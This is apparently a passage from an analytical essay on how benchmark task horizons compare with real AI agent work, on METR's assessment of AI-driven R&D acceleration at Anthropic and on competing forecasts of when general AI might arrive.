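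Part of the difference comes from how the tasks are timed. Naam explains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. A 40-hour task in METR's tests might therefore take an OpenAI specialist 4 hours. Real tasks also tend to be messier than benchmark tasks, which developers choose partly because a program can grade them.

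OpenAI's results vary greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks for monitoring training runs and 35 per cent of tasks for launching them. They succeeded on only 25 per cent of tasks for writing code for the software that runs finished models, although coding is usually a strength of language models. This is possibly because the work depends on knowledge of a company's own systems, which may not have been covered in the models' training data.

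Naam, a writer on technology, argues that benchmark horizons are a very misleading guide to real work. He estimates the 80 per cent horizon at about 9 minutes in Google's data and 16 minutes in OpenAI's, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, real work would be about 20 months behind the benchmarks. That would delay progress but not limit it. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

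OpenAI's results for longer tasks are more encouraging. In October, agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long. So the length of task that agents complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. This is compatible with Naam's finding if agents are learning to do harder tasks without becoming much more reliable at easy ones.

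Reliability matters more to whether these gaps will limit progress, because people can't leave an agent unsupervised if it fails unpredictably on a half-hour task. Unfamiliar circumstances may cause many of these failures, but vague instructions and ordinary mistakes may too, and success rates alone don't show which cause was responsible.

### Whether AI research could close the gaps itself

AI systems might help develop the abilities they lack. In recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this has begun.

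Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed its employees. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On the company's own index of test results, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

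Anthropic's researchers used the models mostly as assistants rather than replacements. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Amdahl's law shows how the company as a whole could still have sped up much less. If 52 per cent of the work became 12 times faster and the rest didn't change, the whole would become 1.9 times faster. The unchanged part could include waiting for experiments to run as well as human judgement.

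METR gave the polls very little weight because employees put little effort into their answers. People can also misjudge their own speed. Hobbs and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20 per cent, although the developers believed the tools had made them faster.

METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident in this conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or unexpected bottlenecks could appear.

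Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

The cause is in dispute too. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

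The main weakness of Anthropic's index, for the argument about limits, is that it consists of tasks that are easy to check. If the doubled pace also applied to anticipation and improvisation, a gap that would have taken six years to close would take three. If it applies only to checkable tasks, these gaps won't close any sooner, and they will make up a growing share of the work that AI can't do.

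AI systems could still help to close a gap that is hard to measure. For example, people might propose a new architecture, and agents could write the code, run the experiments and compare the variants. But the comparison requires a good test of whether a variant handles unfamiliar situations better, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. For now, people would have to design the test, and their share of the work would limit the overall speed-up.

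### Forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress differ by decades. Eli Lifland is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. In response to METR's report on Anthropic, he said he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

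These forecasts do not directly contradict each other. Lifland expressed a worry, which could be reasonable even if he thought the outcome unlikely. The institute reported median dates conditional on general intelligence arriving before 2100. It also used a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Under that definition, a single occupation that depends on judgement in unfamiliar situations could delay the date for years after AI had transformed most of the others. The fast scenario depends mainly on AI's ability to do AI research, so a gap would delay it only if it slowed that research. Two forecasters who agree about the remaining gaps could therefore give very different dates.

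Both sides also made forecasts that don't fit some of the evidence from 2026. The institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and it surveyed its experts in April and May, before the largest gains on ARC-AGI-3. But Naam calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario's estimate of the length of real tasks AI can complete was more than 100 times too high.
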